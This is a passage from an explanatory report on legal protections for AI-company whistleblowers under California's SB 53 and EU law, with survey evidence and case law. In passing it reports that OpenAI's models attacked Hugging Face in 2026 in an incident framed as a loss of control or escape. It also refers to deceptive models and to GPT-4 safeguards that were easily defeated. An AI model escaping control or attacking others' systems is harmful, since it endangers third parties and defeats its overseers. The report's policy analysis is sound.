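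The best direct evidence is a few comments. Koch recalled respondents who thought going straight to a journalist was the only thing they could do about something important. One employee quoted by Wilson and colleagues thought that, for urgent and significant concerns, "anonymous disclosure to journalists might be the most effective approach", but would "prefer more direct and structured channels if they existed". Another employee knew of no government channel and believed using one would have broken their confidentiality agreements.

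Some insiders may favour the press because they don't know what else is available. AIWI quotes one who wasn't well informed about the company's procedures and found it "uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". Asking for the whistleblowing policy might make a manager wonder why. An employee who has never heard of the alternatives hasn't rejected them. With better information, some of these people might go to a regulator, while others would still call a reporter.

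Many insiders aren't sure they have anything to report. Koch told The Cognitive Revolution that about half of the respondents had little confidence in their ability to judge risks. One fairly senior person in a safety role called this an extremely high barrier to speaking up. Koch's impression is that staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind still expect their companies to fix glaring problems. Cases are harder when nobody has decided what behaviour is acceptable, because an insider can't tell whether a report would be justified.

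Nathan Labenz, the podcast's host, had this difficulty himself. In 2022 he tested GPT-4 for OpenAI as an outsider before its release and found its safety measures very easy to defeat. He considered the press, but he didn't know which reporter to trust and worried that a story would attract more investment and speed up the technology. He couldn't think of a regulator who would understand the problem either. At a friend's suggestion he went to OpenAI's board, and OpenAI soon dropped him from the testing programme. He believes that without friends to consult he might have gone to the press, which he thinks would have been a mistake. This is Labenz's own account, and he now donates to AIWI.

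Koch also says that the vast majority of people AIWI talked to would think of raising a concern internally first. This fits research from other industries, but his early conversations were with about 170 AI governance researchers and only "some insiders". Governance researchers' expectations are weak evidence of how insiders actually behave.

A newer survey, which AIWI developed with Coventry University, might give better answers. It asks staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta about disclosure channels and barriers to speaking up. The university's ethics board approved it. To keep out impostors, AIWI asks about trivial details that only insiders would know and looks for contradictory answers.

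Verifying respondents while keeping them anonymous isn't easy. AIWI promises "no metadata collection" but also says it monitors "metadata on survey completion" to detect false responses. AIWI may mean two different kinds of data, but an employee worried about exposure could see a contradiction and close the survey. Every question is optional, including the one about the respondent's employer, and AIWI says it won't compare companies, so the results are unlikely to explain why OpenAI and xAI appear so often among the press stories. AIWI plans to publish a report, but no results seem to be public yet.

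### Reports that nobody can count

Public records can't show how many people use each channel, so a better survey would help. A leak to the press becomes public when the newspaper prints the story. A report to a compliance team or an agency normally stays private, especially when the recipient is careful to protect the insider.

Counting only the cases that become public can greatly overstate how often insiders choose journalists. Suppose that of 100 insiders with a concern, 70 tell their company, 20 tell an official and 10 tell a journalist. Eight of the reports to journalists lead to a story, and three of the other 90 eventually become public, perhaps through a lawsuit or a hearing. The press would then account for eight of the eleven public cases, or nearly three-quarters, even though only a tenth of the insiders went to a journalist.

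The true numbers could be very different, and the press might really be the most popular route, but a collection like AIWI's would look much the same whether or not it is.

Publishing totals need not expose anyone. The SEC reports how many people it has paid, though that counts only successful cases. AI companies could publish totals too. In 2025 AIWI asked them to publish data on how well their internal reporting systems work, and found that no major AI company did. Koch told The Cognitive Revolution that he would like to see how many reports each company receives, how many are anonymous and how many people complain of retaliation. A falling share of anonymous reports might mean that staff were starting to trust the system. From 2027, California's Attorney General must publish an annual summary of reports, which should provide at least one official number to compare with the press stories.

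None of these totals would include insiders who tell nobody. Beri and Baker wanted to compare whistleblowers with people who had seen wrongdoing and kept quiet, but such cases rarely become public. They had to rely on information about the whistleblowers' colleagues, which was too sparse and imprecise to publish. For many AI insiders, the real alternative to calling a journalist may be to say nothing, and there is even less evidence about those who stay silent.

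## What California's SB 53 protects

Staff at the leading American AI companies, most of which have their headquarters in California, depend heavily on SB 53 for legal protection when they report dangers. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It protects some employees who report a grave danger even if nobody has broken a law, which California's general whistleblower statute doesn't do. SB 53 doesn't protect disclosures to journalists.

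Much of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists duties for companies. A large frontier developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. It must also publish summaries of its risk assessments when it releases a new model, report certain safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services (OES), and avoid materially false statements about these risks. The whistleblower rules, in sections 1107 to 1107.2 of the state's Labor Code, depend heavily on these duties, because breaking one is a violation that staff can report.

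It isn't clear how many companies have these duties. A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, and outsiders can't always tell who has passed that threshold. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the only publicly known frontier developers in January 2026 were OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI was a large frontier developer. There are probably more by now, since companies keep training bigger models.

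### Broken rules and lawful dangers

Any employee of a frontier developer can report that the company has violated SB 53. Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, the general whistleblower statute, protects employees who have reasonable cause to believe that the information they report discloses a violation of law. SB 53 leaves that statute in place and confirms that it covers breaches of the new duties. An accountant or a salesperson, for example, could tell the Attorney General that the company lied about following its safety framework or failed to report an incident within the 15 days allowed. LawAI regards this wider range of reportable problems as the law's major success.

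SB 53 protects reports of a danger that breaks no law only when they come from covered employees, those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety, and the danger must result from a catastrophic risk.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

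- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or commit what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escape the control of its developer or user

Lawful activity of the federal government doesn't count, and neither does a model's output if people could find much the same information elsewhere.

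Bullock and Arnold imagined a company whose jailbroken model could do tens of millions of dollars of damage in cyberattacks. That danger would probably fall outside this definition, both because the damage is too small and because a person would presumably be directing the attacks. The company's employees might still have a violation to report, since it misrepresented its test results in public. A large frontier developer may not make a materially false statement about how it follows its own framework, no matter how small the danger is.

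The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is a harder case. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026), citing Politico, reports that the incident fell outside California's disclosure rules. Loss of control over a model, for instance, is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury. If OpenAI had kept quiet about the attack, an ordinary employee would have had no breach of the incident rules to report. A covered employee could have argued that the escape pointed to a future attack costing more than $1 billion, but it is much easier to have reasonable cause to believe that a company missed a deadline.

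Nobody yet knows how many employees are covered. The Labor Code's critical safety incidents include unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) if this leads to a loss of property. LawAI suggests that, on a broad reading, anyone who works on information security is responsible for that risk, so a substantial share of a company's staff could qualify. On a narrow reading, only the safety team would qualify, or only its members who deal with catastrophic risks. A court may have to decide which reading applies. The definition depends on responsibilities rather than rank, so a junior evaluator could qualify when a vice-president of sales would not.

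### Who can receive a report

Covered employees can use both statutes, which have slightly different lists of recipients.

| | Any employee, under section 1102.5 | Covered employee, under section 1107.1 |
|---|---|---|
| What they can report | A violation of law, including SB 53 | A violation of SB 53's company duties, or a danger from a catastrophic risk even if it breaks no law |
| Recipients outside the company | A government or law enforcement agency; a public body conducting an investigation, hearing or inquiry | The Attorney General; a federal authority |
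| Recipients inside the company | A person with authority over the employee; another employee with authority to investigate, discover or correct the violation | A person with authority over the covered employee; another covered employee with authority to investigate, discover or correct the issue |

Neither list includes journalists or outside safety organisations. LawAI points out that public disclosure has no explicit protection, even in extreme circumstances where the danger may be imminent. The covered employee's list also omits OES, the office that receives companies' incident reports. An employee can report a violation to OES under section 1102.5 because it is a government agency, but a covered employee who warns it about a danger that breaks no law may have no protection.

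Senator Grassley wants insiders to come to Congress, but SB 53 may not protect those who do. The law covers disclosures to a "federal authority" but doesn't define the term. LawAI thinks the term is broad but may not include members of Congress. Princeton researcher Sophie Luskin has the same doubt. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (2025), she contrasts SB 53 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a federal corporate fraud law that protects disclosures to members of Congress.

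A court could decide either way on whether a member of Congress is a "federal authority". Members are federal officials, and courts must interpret SB 53 liberally. But an "authority" may mean a body that can act on a report, and one member can do little more than ask questions. An insider reporting a violation would probably be safer going to a committee that is already holding an inquiry, since section 1102.5 protects people who give information to a public body conducting one. An insider reporting a danger that breaks no law would be safer going to the Attorney General. Luskin also asks whether "Attorney General" means California's or the federal one. It is almost certainly California's, because SB 53 lets covered employees use the state Attorney General's hotline.

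### From the first notice to the annual summary

A frontier developer must tell its covered employees about their rights. It can either display a notice in every workplace, with an equivalent for new and remote staff, or send each covered employee a written notice every year and make sure they acknowledge it. A company that sends individual notices has to decide who is covered, so an employee who later has to prove they were covered could use the notice as evidence. A cautious employer may prefer the workplace display because it doesn't identify who is covered.

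Large frontier developers must also offer an internal process through which covered employees can report anonymously. The company must give the person who made the report monthly updates on the investigation and on what it has done in response. When the bill was before the Senate in April 2025, its sponsors wrote that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Microsoft already had internal processes, so requiring a channel may have changed little at those companies. The monthly updates may matter more, since an employee who hears nothing useful for a month or two knows to take the concern elsewhere.

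The anonymous reporting process has to be "reasonable", but the Legislature didn't define the word. LawAI worries that a company could let the process be run by its own lawyers, whose duty is to the company, or by an executive who might be the subject of a report. Nothing in SB 53 explicitly stops the company from trying to identify the author of an anonymous report, which may be easy if few people can use the channel. An employee needs only good faith to use the process but needs reasonable cause to be protected against retaliation. Someone with an honest worry and weak evidence could therefore use the channel correctly and still have no claim under SB 53 if the company identified and fired them.

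At least once a quarter, the company must share these reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except those accused in a report. Concerns should therefore reach the directors even if the compliance team would prefer to withhold them.

The National Law Review notes that a covered employee can sue a company that retaliates, whereas only the Attorney General can sue a company for breaking its transparency duties. The employee must first show that the protected report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the dismissal or other harm. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing for legitimate and independent reasons. This standard is hard for the company to meet, which helps employees whose managers never put the real reason in writing.

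The employee can also ask a court for a temporary order while the case continues, which might mean getting the job back. The court should grant an appropriate order if there is reasonable cause to believe a violation occurred, and it must consider whether letting the retaliation stand would scare other covered employees into silence. An appeal by the company doesn't suspend the order. The company can still discipline or dismiss the employee for unrelated conduct.

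A court may make the company pay the reasonable legal fees of an employee who wins, but whether the employee can also recover damages is less certain. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector*, written for employers, says that covered employees may seek damages for any harm suffered. But Luskin notes that the statute doesn't specify back pay, compensatory damages or punitive damages, so she expects more litigation. She adds that companies can still require employees to settle disputes by private arbitration. She thinks AI employees in California may do better with an older, judge-made claim for dismissals that violate public policy.

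The Labor Commissioner can fine an employer up to $10,000 per retaliation violation, according to LawAI, and SB 53 didn't raise that limit. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in $10,000 in under eleven minutes, so the fine is unlikely to deter a large frontier developer. If anything does, it will be the employee's lawsuit or the publicity. SB 53 sets much higher penalties, up to $1 million per violation, for companies that break its transparency requirements.

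The Legislature exempted covered employees' reports from the California Public Records Act, so a journalist can't obtain them through a public-records request. The exemption doesn't guarantee that an employee's name stays with the officials who first receive the report. The Attorney General may send the report to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies. Before doing so, the Attorney General must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security, a list that doesn't include the employee's confidentiality.

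The hotline offers somewhat more protection. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), officials must keep the caller's and employer's identities confidential during the initial review of a call. The general hotline law doesn't require confidentiality after that review. An employee who wants lasting confidentiality would need to withhold their name from the start or have a lawyer make the report.

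From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must send the Legislature and the Governor an annual summary of covered employees' reports, with the information anonymised and combined. It will include only reports the Attorney General has reviewed. Reports made inside the company or to a federal authority won't appear, and reports from people who aren't covered employees needn't appear. A low number in the first summary could mean that few people had a concern, that few trusted the state, or that most went to their managers. The summary must also leave out anything that would compromise an employee's confidentiality, which may leave little to publish if there are only two or three reports.

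### What lawmakers cut

Earlier versions of the bill would have protected far more people. The version the Senate Judiciary Committee considered in April 2025 would have protected every employee of a covered developer who reported a "critical risk". The bill's sponsors argued that such reports needed protection because dangerous behaviour at an AI company "might not today be illegal". By mid-2025, the bill also covered contractors, according to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

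Lawmakers rewrote the whistleblower section between 2 and 5 September 2025, days before the final votes. The San Francisco Public Press, a local news outlet, reports that early drafts had protected contractors, board members and corporate officers as well as employees. The new text protected only employees, and only those with responsibility for critical safety incidents were protected if they reported a danger that broke no law. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), dated 11 September, notes that this leaves red-teamers (people who deliberately attack a model to find its weaknesses) and auditors from outside the company unprotected. In the same round of cuts, lawmakers removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and reduced the maximum penalty for companies from $10 million to $1 million.

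The dangers covered also changed. The April bill covered any sufficiently destructive cyberattack, but the final law covers only those with no meaningful human oversight. It therefore doesn't cover a model that helps a criminal gang shut down a power grid if the gang is directing the model. But the threshold for deaths and injuries fell from more than 100 people to more than 50.

Leaving out contractors and outside evaluators matters because AI companies often rely on them for safety work. Ganz and Koch argue that, apart from insiders willing to risk their careers, outside evaluators are best placed to oversee models because they don't face the same conflicting incentives. But a company can use a nondisclosure agreement to stop them from taking a concern to its board, a regulator or the public.

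Ganz and Koch think a good lawyer could still argue that SB 53 covers certain contractors, and LawAI makes a similar point about people who work full-time for one company on long contracts. Greenberg Traurig, which has no obvious reason to exaggerate employees' rights, warns companies that California defines "employee" broadly and can hold more than one company responsible as an employer. An evaluator at an independent testing organisation would have more trouble making this argument than someone who works in the AI company's office every day.

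### Whether the protection is an illusion

Critics say the law is much less protective than it looks. The San Francisco Public Press argues that many well-known insiders who criticised AI companies would have had no protection, either because of their jobs or because they spoke up before anyone was harmed. It adds that federal whistleblower laws for aviation, cars and railways cover contractors and apply even if no accident has happened. Margaux Ewen of The Signals Network, a whistleblower support non-profit that had backed an early draft, thinks the narrower definition threatens transparency in an industry with little regulation.

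Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, another early supporter, says an employee would need "a crystal ball" to prove that a particular risk would cause enough damage. The statute requires only reasonable cause to believe it would, not proof, but she is right that the threshold is hard to apply to an AI model. An engineer may have good evidence that a model is dangerous but no sensible way to estimate whether it would kill 20 people or 200. LawAI worries that this uncertainty will discourage people from reporting, and notes that New York's existing law protects reports of significant harm to even one person. In California, even hundreds of deaths might not count if they happened at different times and in different ways, because they wouldn't arise from a single incident.

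Covered employees can report a catastrophic risk, which by definition hasn't happened yet, and protecting those reports is most of what the covered-employee rule is for. They can also report a false safety statement or a broken framework before anyone is hurt. The San Francisco Public Press therefore goes too far in reporting that SB 53 offers no protection before harm occurs, except to someone who predicts a catastrophe. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident do involve harm that has already happened, but that list determines which jobs make someone a covered employee and doesn't limit what that person can report.

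When the Public Press asked whether employees could report a problem before it caused harm, Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, said, "I think it would be before or after," which is roughly right. He also called the law "a very bold new step" because it protects reports about practices that may be legal. That protection was new for California's AI companies, but the other safety laws the Public Press examined had offered it for years. Shortly after SB 53 passed, Wiener said he couldn't recall the details of the late amendments, and his office declined to say who had been involved.

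Sunny Gandhi of Encode, a group that co-sponsored the bill, defended its limits on who is protected. He told the Public Press that if too many people could claim protection, more of them might use it unfairly against the companies, and that his group took the companies' worries about trade secrets seriously. The worry about trade secrets would be a good reason to limit who can receive a report, but it is a weaker reason to exclude contractors, because SB 53 already protects only reports made to officials or people inside the company. A contractor who tells the Attorney General about a dangerous model exposes no more of the company's secrets than an employee who does the same.

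Business groups thought even the narrow version went too far. In a joint letter, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association argued that existing law already protected employees who report violations, and that a clear line between legal and illegal conduct lets everyone know who is protected. They called the terms of the new danger test "inherently subjective". They have a point about clarity, and Rosenberg's complaint from the other side suggests the same. But protecting only reports of illegal conduct would have left a safety evaluator unprotected in the situation the sponsors were worried about.

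Calling the law's protection an "illusion" seems about right for outside evaluators but wrong for safety researchers employed by the company. For other employees, the law is nearly useless unless the company has broken a rule.

### When the report reveals no violation

SB 53 protects a covered employee who reports a danger even if the company has broken no law, but the Attorney General may not be able to do much about the danger. The law allows penalties when a large frontier developer fails to publish a required document, makes a false statement, fails to report an incident or doesn't follow its own framework, but not for having a dangerous model. LawAI concludes that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene unless there has been a violation, that OES lacks clear powers to make companies change their behaviour, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over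 these risks.

The Attorney General can still pass the report to people who might act, including state legislators and the federal government. A warning could therefore reach Congress even if the employee would have lost protection by going to a member directly. Officials could also check the facts for a violation the employee hadn't noticed. For example, if the model is as dangerous as the report claims, the company's published risk summary may be misleading. The office would need technical staff to see this, and Ganz and Koch report that it has announced plans to hire an AI expert. They hope this need for expertise will be one of the law's most useful effects.

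They also object that SB 53 puts the burden on the wrong people. A company has to publish summaries of its assessments, but it doesn't have to tell the state about a specific new danger until harm has occurred, apart from a few cases involving deceptive models. Until then the state may depend on an employee who is willing to risk their career.

### No sign of a change in 2026

OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 on 21 August 2026, a month after its models attacked Hugging Face. According to Constantin, it wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, require developers to monitor them for serious incidents, and set stronger cybersecurity rules throughout development. None of the requests she describes concerned whistleblowers. A wider definition of an incident could still have helped insiders indirectly by giving them more violations to report.

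The legislative session ended on 31 August, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*, which left only ten days after the request to pass anything. The main bills in that round-up concern children's safety online, personal data and automated decisions at work, and none amends SB 53's whistleblower rules. The 2025 text therefore seems to remain in force, unless a less prominent bill changed it.

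Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing in September. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent audits, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of auditors, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. In April 2025, AB 1405 also contained some whistleblower protection for auditors' employees, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee, but CBS News doesn't mention it in its account of the signed law. If the protection survived, it could fill part of the gap SB 53 left for outside evaluators.

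The state's online form isn't much help to insiders either. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to a confidential portal for critical safety incidents and companies' summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, but it lists no category for whistleblowers. An employee could report an incident there as a member of the public, but officials only have to review the reports that companies send. Someone who uses the portal to warn about a danger that breaks no law would also be writing to an office that isn't on the law's list of recipients for covered employees. The Legislature's route for that warning is the Attorney General's general hotline, which also takes calls about violations in every other industry.

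### The evaluator's nine days

The evaluator in San Francisco is almost certainly a covered employee if they are on the company's payroll. They test whether AI models will help with biological weapons, one of the catastrophic risks the statute names. Harm from such a risk is a critical safety incident. If they worked for an outside testing firm, SB 53 would probably not protect them.

The shortened testing is much less clearly a violation. The company never promised a particular length of testing, and five days still counts as testing. The evaluator would need to find another commitment in the framework that the company broke, such as completing particular experiments or having outside experts check the results. If the company changed the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification, so the deadline would fall after the launch.

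The company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments by the day it releases the model. If the summary implied that the company had tested this model as thoroughly as earlier ones, it might be misleading, and any employee could report it. But the company could wait until that day to publish it, and until then employees would have no statement to report. Even afterwards, the company could defend itself by showing that the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

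The evaluator could instead report a danger, but the strength of that case depends on what the tests have shown so far. If the model has already given expert-level help with a dangerous pathogen, and the information isn't readily available elsewhere, the evaluator has a strong case for protection. If they know only that the company cut the testing short, they have evidence that nobody knows how dangerous the model is, which is not quite the same as evidence that it is dangerous. So a company that tests less leaves its staff with less evidence to justify a protected report. A sympathetic court might accept that releasing a barely tested model is itself a specific and substantial danger, but the evaluator can't count on it.

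The employees could tell a manager today and the Attorney General tomorrow, because SB 53 doesn't require them to try the company first and they don't lose protection by going to both. The anonymous internal process is too slow on its own, since the first monthly update could arrive three weeks after the launch and the directors might not see the report for three months. The Attorney General could contact the company sooner, but SB 53 gives that office no explicit power to delay a release.

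Calling a reporter would be quicker, but SB 53 wouldn't protect it. The ban on restrictive contracts applies only to disclosures to the permitted recipients, so the company could try to enforce the evaluator's nondisclosure agreement. It could also fire the evaluator for the leak without violating section 1107.1. An earlier report to the Attorney General would still be protected, but the company could use the leak as the independent reason it has to prove for the firing. If it showed clearly that it would have fired anyone who leaked test plans to a newspaper, the evaluator would probably lose the retaliation claim.

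## What EU law protects

An employee in the European Union can sometimes take a concern to a journalist and keep legal protection, which SB 53 never allows. The rules come from *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), usually called the Whistleblower Directive, which applies to many industries. It requires member states to write certain minimum protections into their own laws, so countries may give whistleblowers more protection but not less. An employee who loses their job would normally sue under their country's version of the rules.

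Every member state had passed its own version of the EU law by July 2025, according to a guide by Koivula and Koch published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk. Koivula and Koch add that in 2024 the European Commission, the EU's executive, found that several countries needed to improve their laws, including the protection against retaliation.

### How the AI Act came under the Directive

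When the EU adopted the Directive, it listed the fields of law that people could report on, such as product safety, consumer protection, data protection and the security of computer networks, but AI was not a separate field. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, fills this gap. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*, the Directive "shall apply to the reporting of infringements" of the AI Act and to the protection of people who report them.

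Pingen (2026), in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, reports that the Directive didn't automatically cover AI Act infringements until 2 August 2026, although some earlier reports qualified because they also concerned, for example, product safety or privacy. AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) goes further, arguing that the AI Act is itself a product safety law, so the Directive covered it all along. That argument still matters to anyone who reported an infringement before that date and then lost their job.

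The EU amended the AI Act days before the protection was due to start. The National Law Review reported that the amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. It is unclear whether they also changed Article 87, because the Commission and AIWI gave the August 2026 start date months before the amendments took effect. A lawyer could confirm the date for an employee who plans to rely on it.

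The postponement reduces what people can report, since a company can't breach a duty that doesn't apply yet. Staff at frontier AI companies will usually care more about the separate duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots.

### Who qualifies, and what they can report

The Directive covers far more people than SB 53 does. Besides employees, it covers self-employed people, shareholders, board members, volunteers, trainees and anyone who works under the direction of a contractor, subcontractor or supplier. Former staff qualify, and so do job applicants who learned of a breach during recruitment. An evaluator at an outside testing firm, whom California's lawmakers left out, would qualify in the EU. An accountant would also qualify, because protection doesn't depend on whether someone's job involves safety.

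EU law extends some protection to colleagues and relatives who could suffer at work because of a whistleblower's report, and to "facilitators", people who help with the report in confidence. Koivula and Koch point out that only individuals can be facilitators, so a support organisation such as AIWI doesn't qualify.

To be protected, a whistleblower needs reasonable grounds to believe that the information was true when they reported it and that it fell within the Directive's scope. They don't need proof, and they don't lose protection if they turn out to be wrong. They can report a reasonable suspicion, an attempt to hide a breach, or a breach that hasn't happened yet but is "very likely to occur".

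But the information has to concern a breach, which the Directive defines as something that is unlawful or that defeats the object or purpose of the EU's rules. The second half of the definition covers some loopholes. If a company presented a new model as a minor update to avoid assessing the risks again, an employee could argue that this defeated the AI Act's purpose, even if it technically complied with the Act. A danger that no rule addresses would still fall outside the definition, and the Directive has no equivalent of SB 53's protection for covered employees who report a lawful danger.

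This gap is probably smaller than it sounds. Blueprint for Free Speech's *EU launches world’s first whistleblower mailbox for AI* explains that the AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess the risks and take measures to reduce them. A company that has done little about a very dangerous model may well be breaking this duty. An employee can then report that failure as a breach, even if the danger alone isn't one.

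Article 2(8) of the European Union's AI Act exempts research, testing and development of a model before a company puts it on the market or into service, except for tests in real-world conditions. Koivula and Koch also think it is unclear whether protection covers risks that arise only from a company's internal use of a model. An employee who had warned about the tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face might therefore have had no AI Act infringement to report, and might have had to argue instead that the company was breaking the EU's network security rules.

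### From the first report to a court case

Whistleblowers in the EU can report to their employer, to a public authority or to both, in either order. Member states must encourage people to try the employer first, but only if the employer can deal with the problem effectively and the person sees no risk of retaliation. Companies with 50 or more workers must have an internal channel.

Under the Directive, the recipient must acknowledge a report within seven days. It must then give feedback within three months, which a public authority can extend to six in justified cases. Feedback means telling the whistleblower what action the recipient has taken or plans to take, and why. An authority must also tell the whistleblower the final outcome of any investigation.

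The people who handle a report can't reveal the whistleblower's identity, or any information that could identify them, to anyone else without the whistleblower's explicit consent. The exception is when the law requires disclosure for an official investigation or a court case. The authority must then normally warn the whistleblower first and explain its reasons in writing. Countries decide whether authorities must accept anonymous reports, but someone who reports anonymously keeps their protection if the company later identifies them.

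The Directive forbids many kinds of retaliation short of dismissal, including the subtle kinds that some insiders fear, such as a poor appraisal, a refusal of training or promotion, or ostracism. EU law also shifts much of the burden of proof to the employer. Once an employee proves that they made a report and then suffered harm, the court must presume that the harm was retaliation unless the employer proves that it had "duly justified grounds". In California, a covered employee must first show that the report probably contributed to the harm.

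Courts in the EU must also be able to order temporary relief and full compensation, though the details depend on national law. A company can't avoid any of this with a contract, even one that sends disputes to private arbitration.

A whistleblower who follows the Directive doesn't breach a nondisclosure agreement or any other restriction on disclosing information, and the company can't successfully sue them for defamation or for revealing trade secrets. The main condition is that the whistleblower had reasonable grounds to believe the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. It would be hard to argue that a whistleblower needed to reveal the exact prompts that get a model to help with a weapon. The immunity doesn't cover crimes committed to get the information, such as hacking into a colleague's account, and the Directive leaves the rules on classified information and legal privilege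 in place.

### The AI Office's reporting tool

Until recently, it was unclear whether insiders could safely report concerns about the biggest models to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models. On 24 November 2025 the Office opened an online tool for such reports. AIWI calls it the world's first whistleblowing channel specialising in AI.

The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* is for people with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose models, or of other AI systems that the AI Office supervises. They can write in any official EU language, attach documents and withhold their names. A secure inbox lets the Office ask questions and report progress while the whistleblower stays anonymous. People without a professional connection can use a separate complaints tool, but those complaints can't be anonymous, according to Latvijas Banka's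 *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act*.

According to Pingen, the Office has promised to confirm receipt of a report within seven working days, say within fourteen working days whether it is competent to handle the case, and give feedback within three months, or six in exceptional circumstances. AIWI says that only three designated staff receive the reports and that they need the whistleblower's consent before sharing identifying information with third parties.

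The Directive's confidentiality rules bind national authorities. AIWI says the AI Office has voluntarily promised to meet the same standard, the first EU-level body to do so. AIWI advised the Office as it drafted these policies, so it isn't a neutral judge, and it admits that it can't check how well they work in practice. Koivula and Koch, writing before the tool opened, expected national authorities to offer the strongest protection. But the Directive protects people from retaliation on the same terms whether they report to a national authority or to an EU body such as the Office.

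The Office invites more reports than the Directive protects. As AIWI quotes it, the Office welcomes information about possible AI Act violations and "any other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust". Someone could report a danger that involves no broken rule and later learn that they had no claim against their employer. The Office's promise of confidentiality would still apply, but an employee who also needs legal protection should say in the report which rule they think the company is breaking.

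Nobody outside the Commission seems to know how many people have used the tool. The Commission's page about it gives no figures. The Directive requires member states to send the Commission annual statistics on reports to their authorities, if those statistics exist centrally, but this duty doesn't cover the Commission's own channels.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models itself, request information and corrective measures from the companies that provide them, and impose sanctions. A good report could therefore help officials decide which test to repeat or which records to request. The Commission's AI Office has more than 125 staff, including technology specialists and a unit for AI safety, so it may be better placed than most authorities to understand a warning about a model. But few of those staff will work on any one model, and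 it is too early to know how the Office will use these powers.

### When the law protects a leak to the press

Article 15 of the Directive covers public disclosures, which it defines as making information about a breach available in the public domain. A whistleblower who goes public keeps the protections described above if they meet any one of three conditions:

1. They have already reported to an authority, either directly or after reporting to their employer, and nobody took appropriate action within the three or six months allowed.
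2. They have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, for example because there is an emergency or a risk of irreversible damage.
3. They have reasonable grounds to believe that reporting to an authority would carry a risk of retaliation, or that the authority is unlikely to deal with the breach effectively because of the particular circumstances. Someone might destroy the evidence, for instance, or the authority might be colluding with the company.

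The first condition in Article 15 requires a report to an authority, whether or not the person also reported internally. Koivula and Koch say it applies to someone who has reported "internally or externally", but an internal report alone is not enough. An employee who complained only to the compliance team and heard nothing for three months would still have to tell an authority and wait again, unless another condition applied.

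The second condition has no waiting period and doesn't require an earlier report to anyone. Because it uses the word "may", the whistleblower needs only reasonable grounds to believe that the danger is possible. But there still has to be a breach, so this exception doesn't protect someone who reveals a serious danger that no EU rule addresses.

Much depends on how courts read the third condition. If any risk of retaliation were enough, nearly every whistleblower could go straight to the press, since an employer might retaliate against almost anyone who reports it. The other two conditions would then be almost pointless. Courts will probably want a specific reason to think that a report to the authority would expose the person to retaliation. They may also give little weight to a general belief that officials don't understand AI, however common among insiders. Article 15 refers to the circumstances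 of the particular case, and its examples involve hidden evidence and corrupt or compromised authorities.

A whistleblower who meets one of the conditions, speaks to a newspaper on condition of anonymity and is later identified has the same protection under the Directive as a named source. Protection is less certain for a tip that the newspaper never prints, because the tip hasn't put anything in the public domain. Article 15 does not apply where a country has its own system for protecting people who give information directly to the press.

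Koivula and Koch write that member states have put Article 15 into law in different ways, often with restrictions that make going public a last resort. An insider would need to read the national law before relying on the Directive's wording. No reported case seems to apply these conditions to an AI company.

### Halet v Luxembourg

The most important European judgment on leaks to journalists comes from the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which is not an EU court. It applies the European Convention on Human Rights, whose Article 10 protects freedom of expression.

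Raphaël Halet worked for the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) in Luxembourg. After another employee, Antoine Deltour, leaked documents about very favourable tax deals between multinational companies and the Luxembourg authorities, Halet gave a journalist 16 more documents, 14 of them tax returns. PwC dismissed him, and a Luxembourg court fined him €1,000 and ordered him to pay PwC a symbolic €1. Voorhoof (2023), in *Case Law Strasbourg Halet v Luxembourg LuxLeaks Grand Chamber Strengthens Whistleblowers Protection*, explains that a smaller panel of the Strasbourg court ruled against Halet in 2021. The Grand Chamber reversed that ruling in February 2023 and found, by twelve votes to five, that his conviction had violated Article 10.

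The judges used six criteria from an earlier case, Guja v Moldova (2008). Under these criteria, judges check whether the whistleblower had another channel and acted in good faith, and whether the information was authentic. They also weigh the public interest in the information against the harm to the employer, and consider how severe the punishment was.

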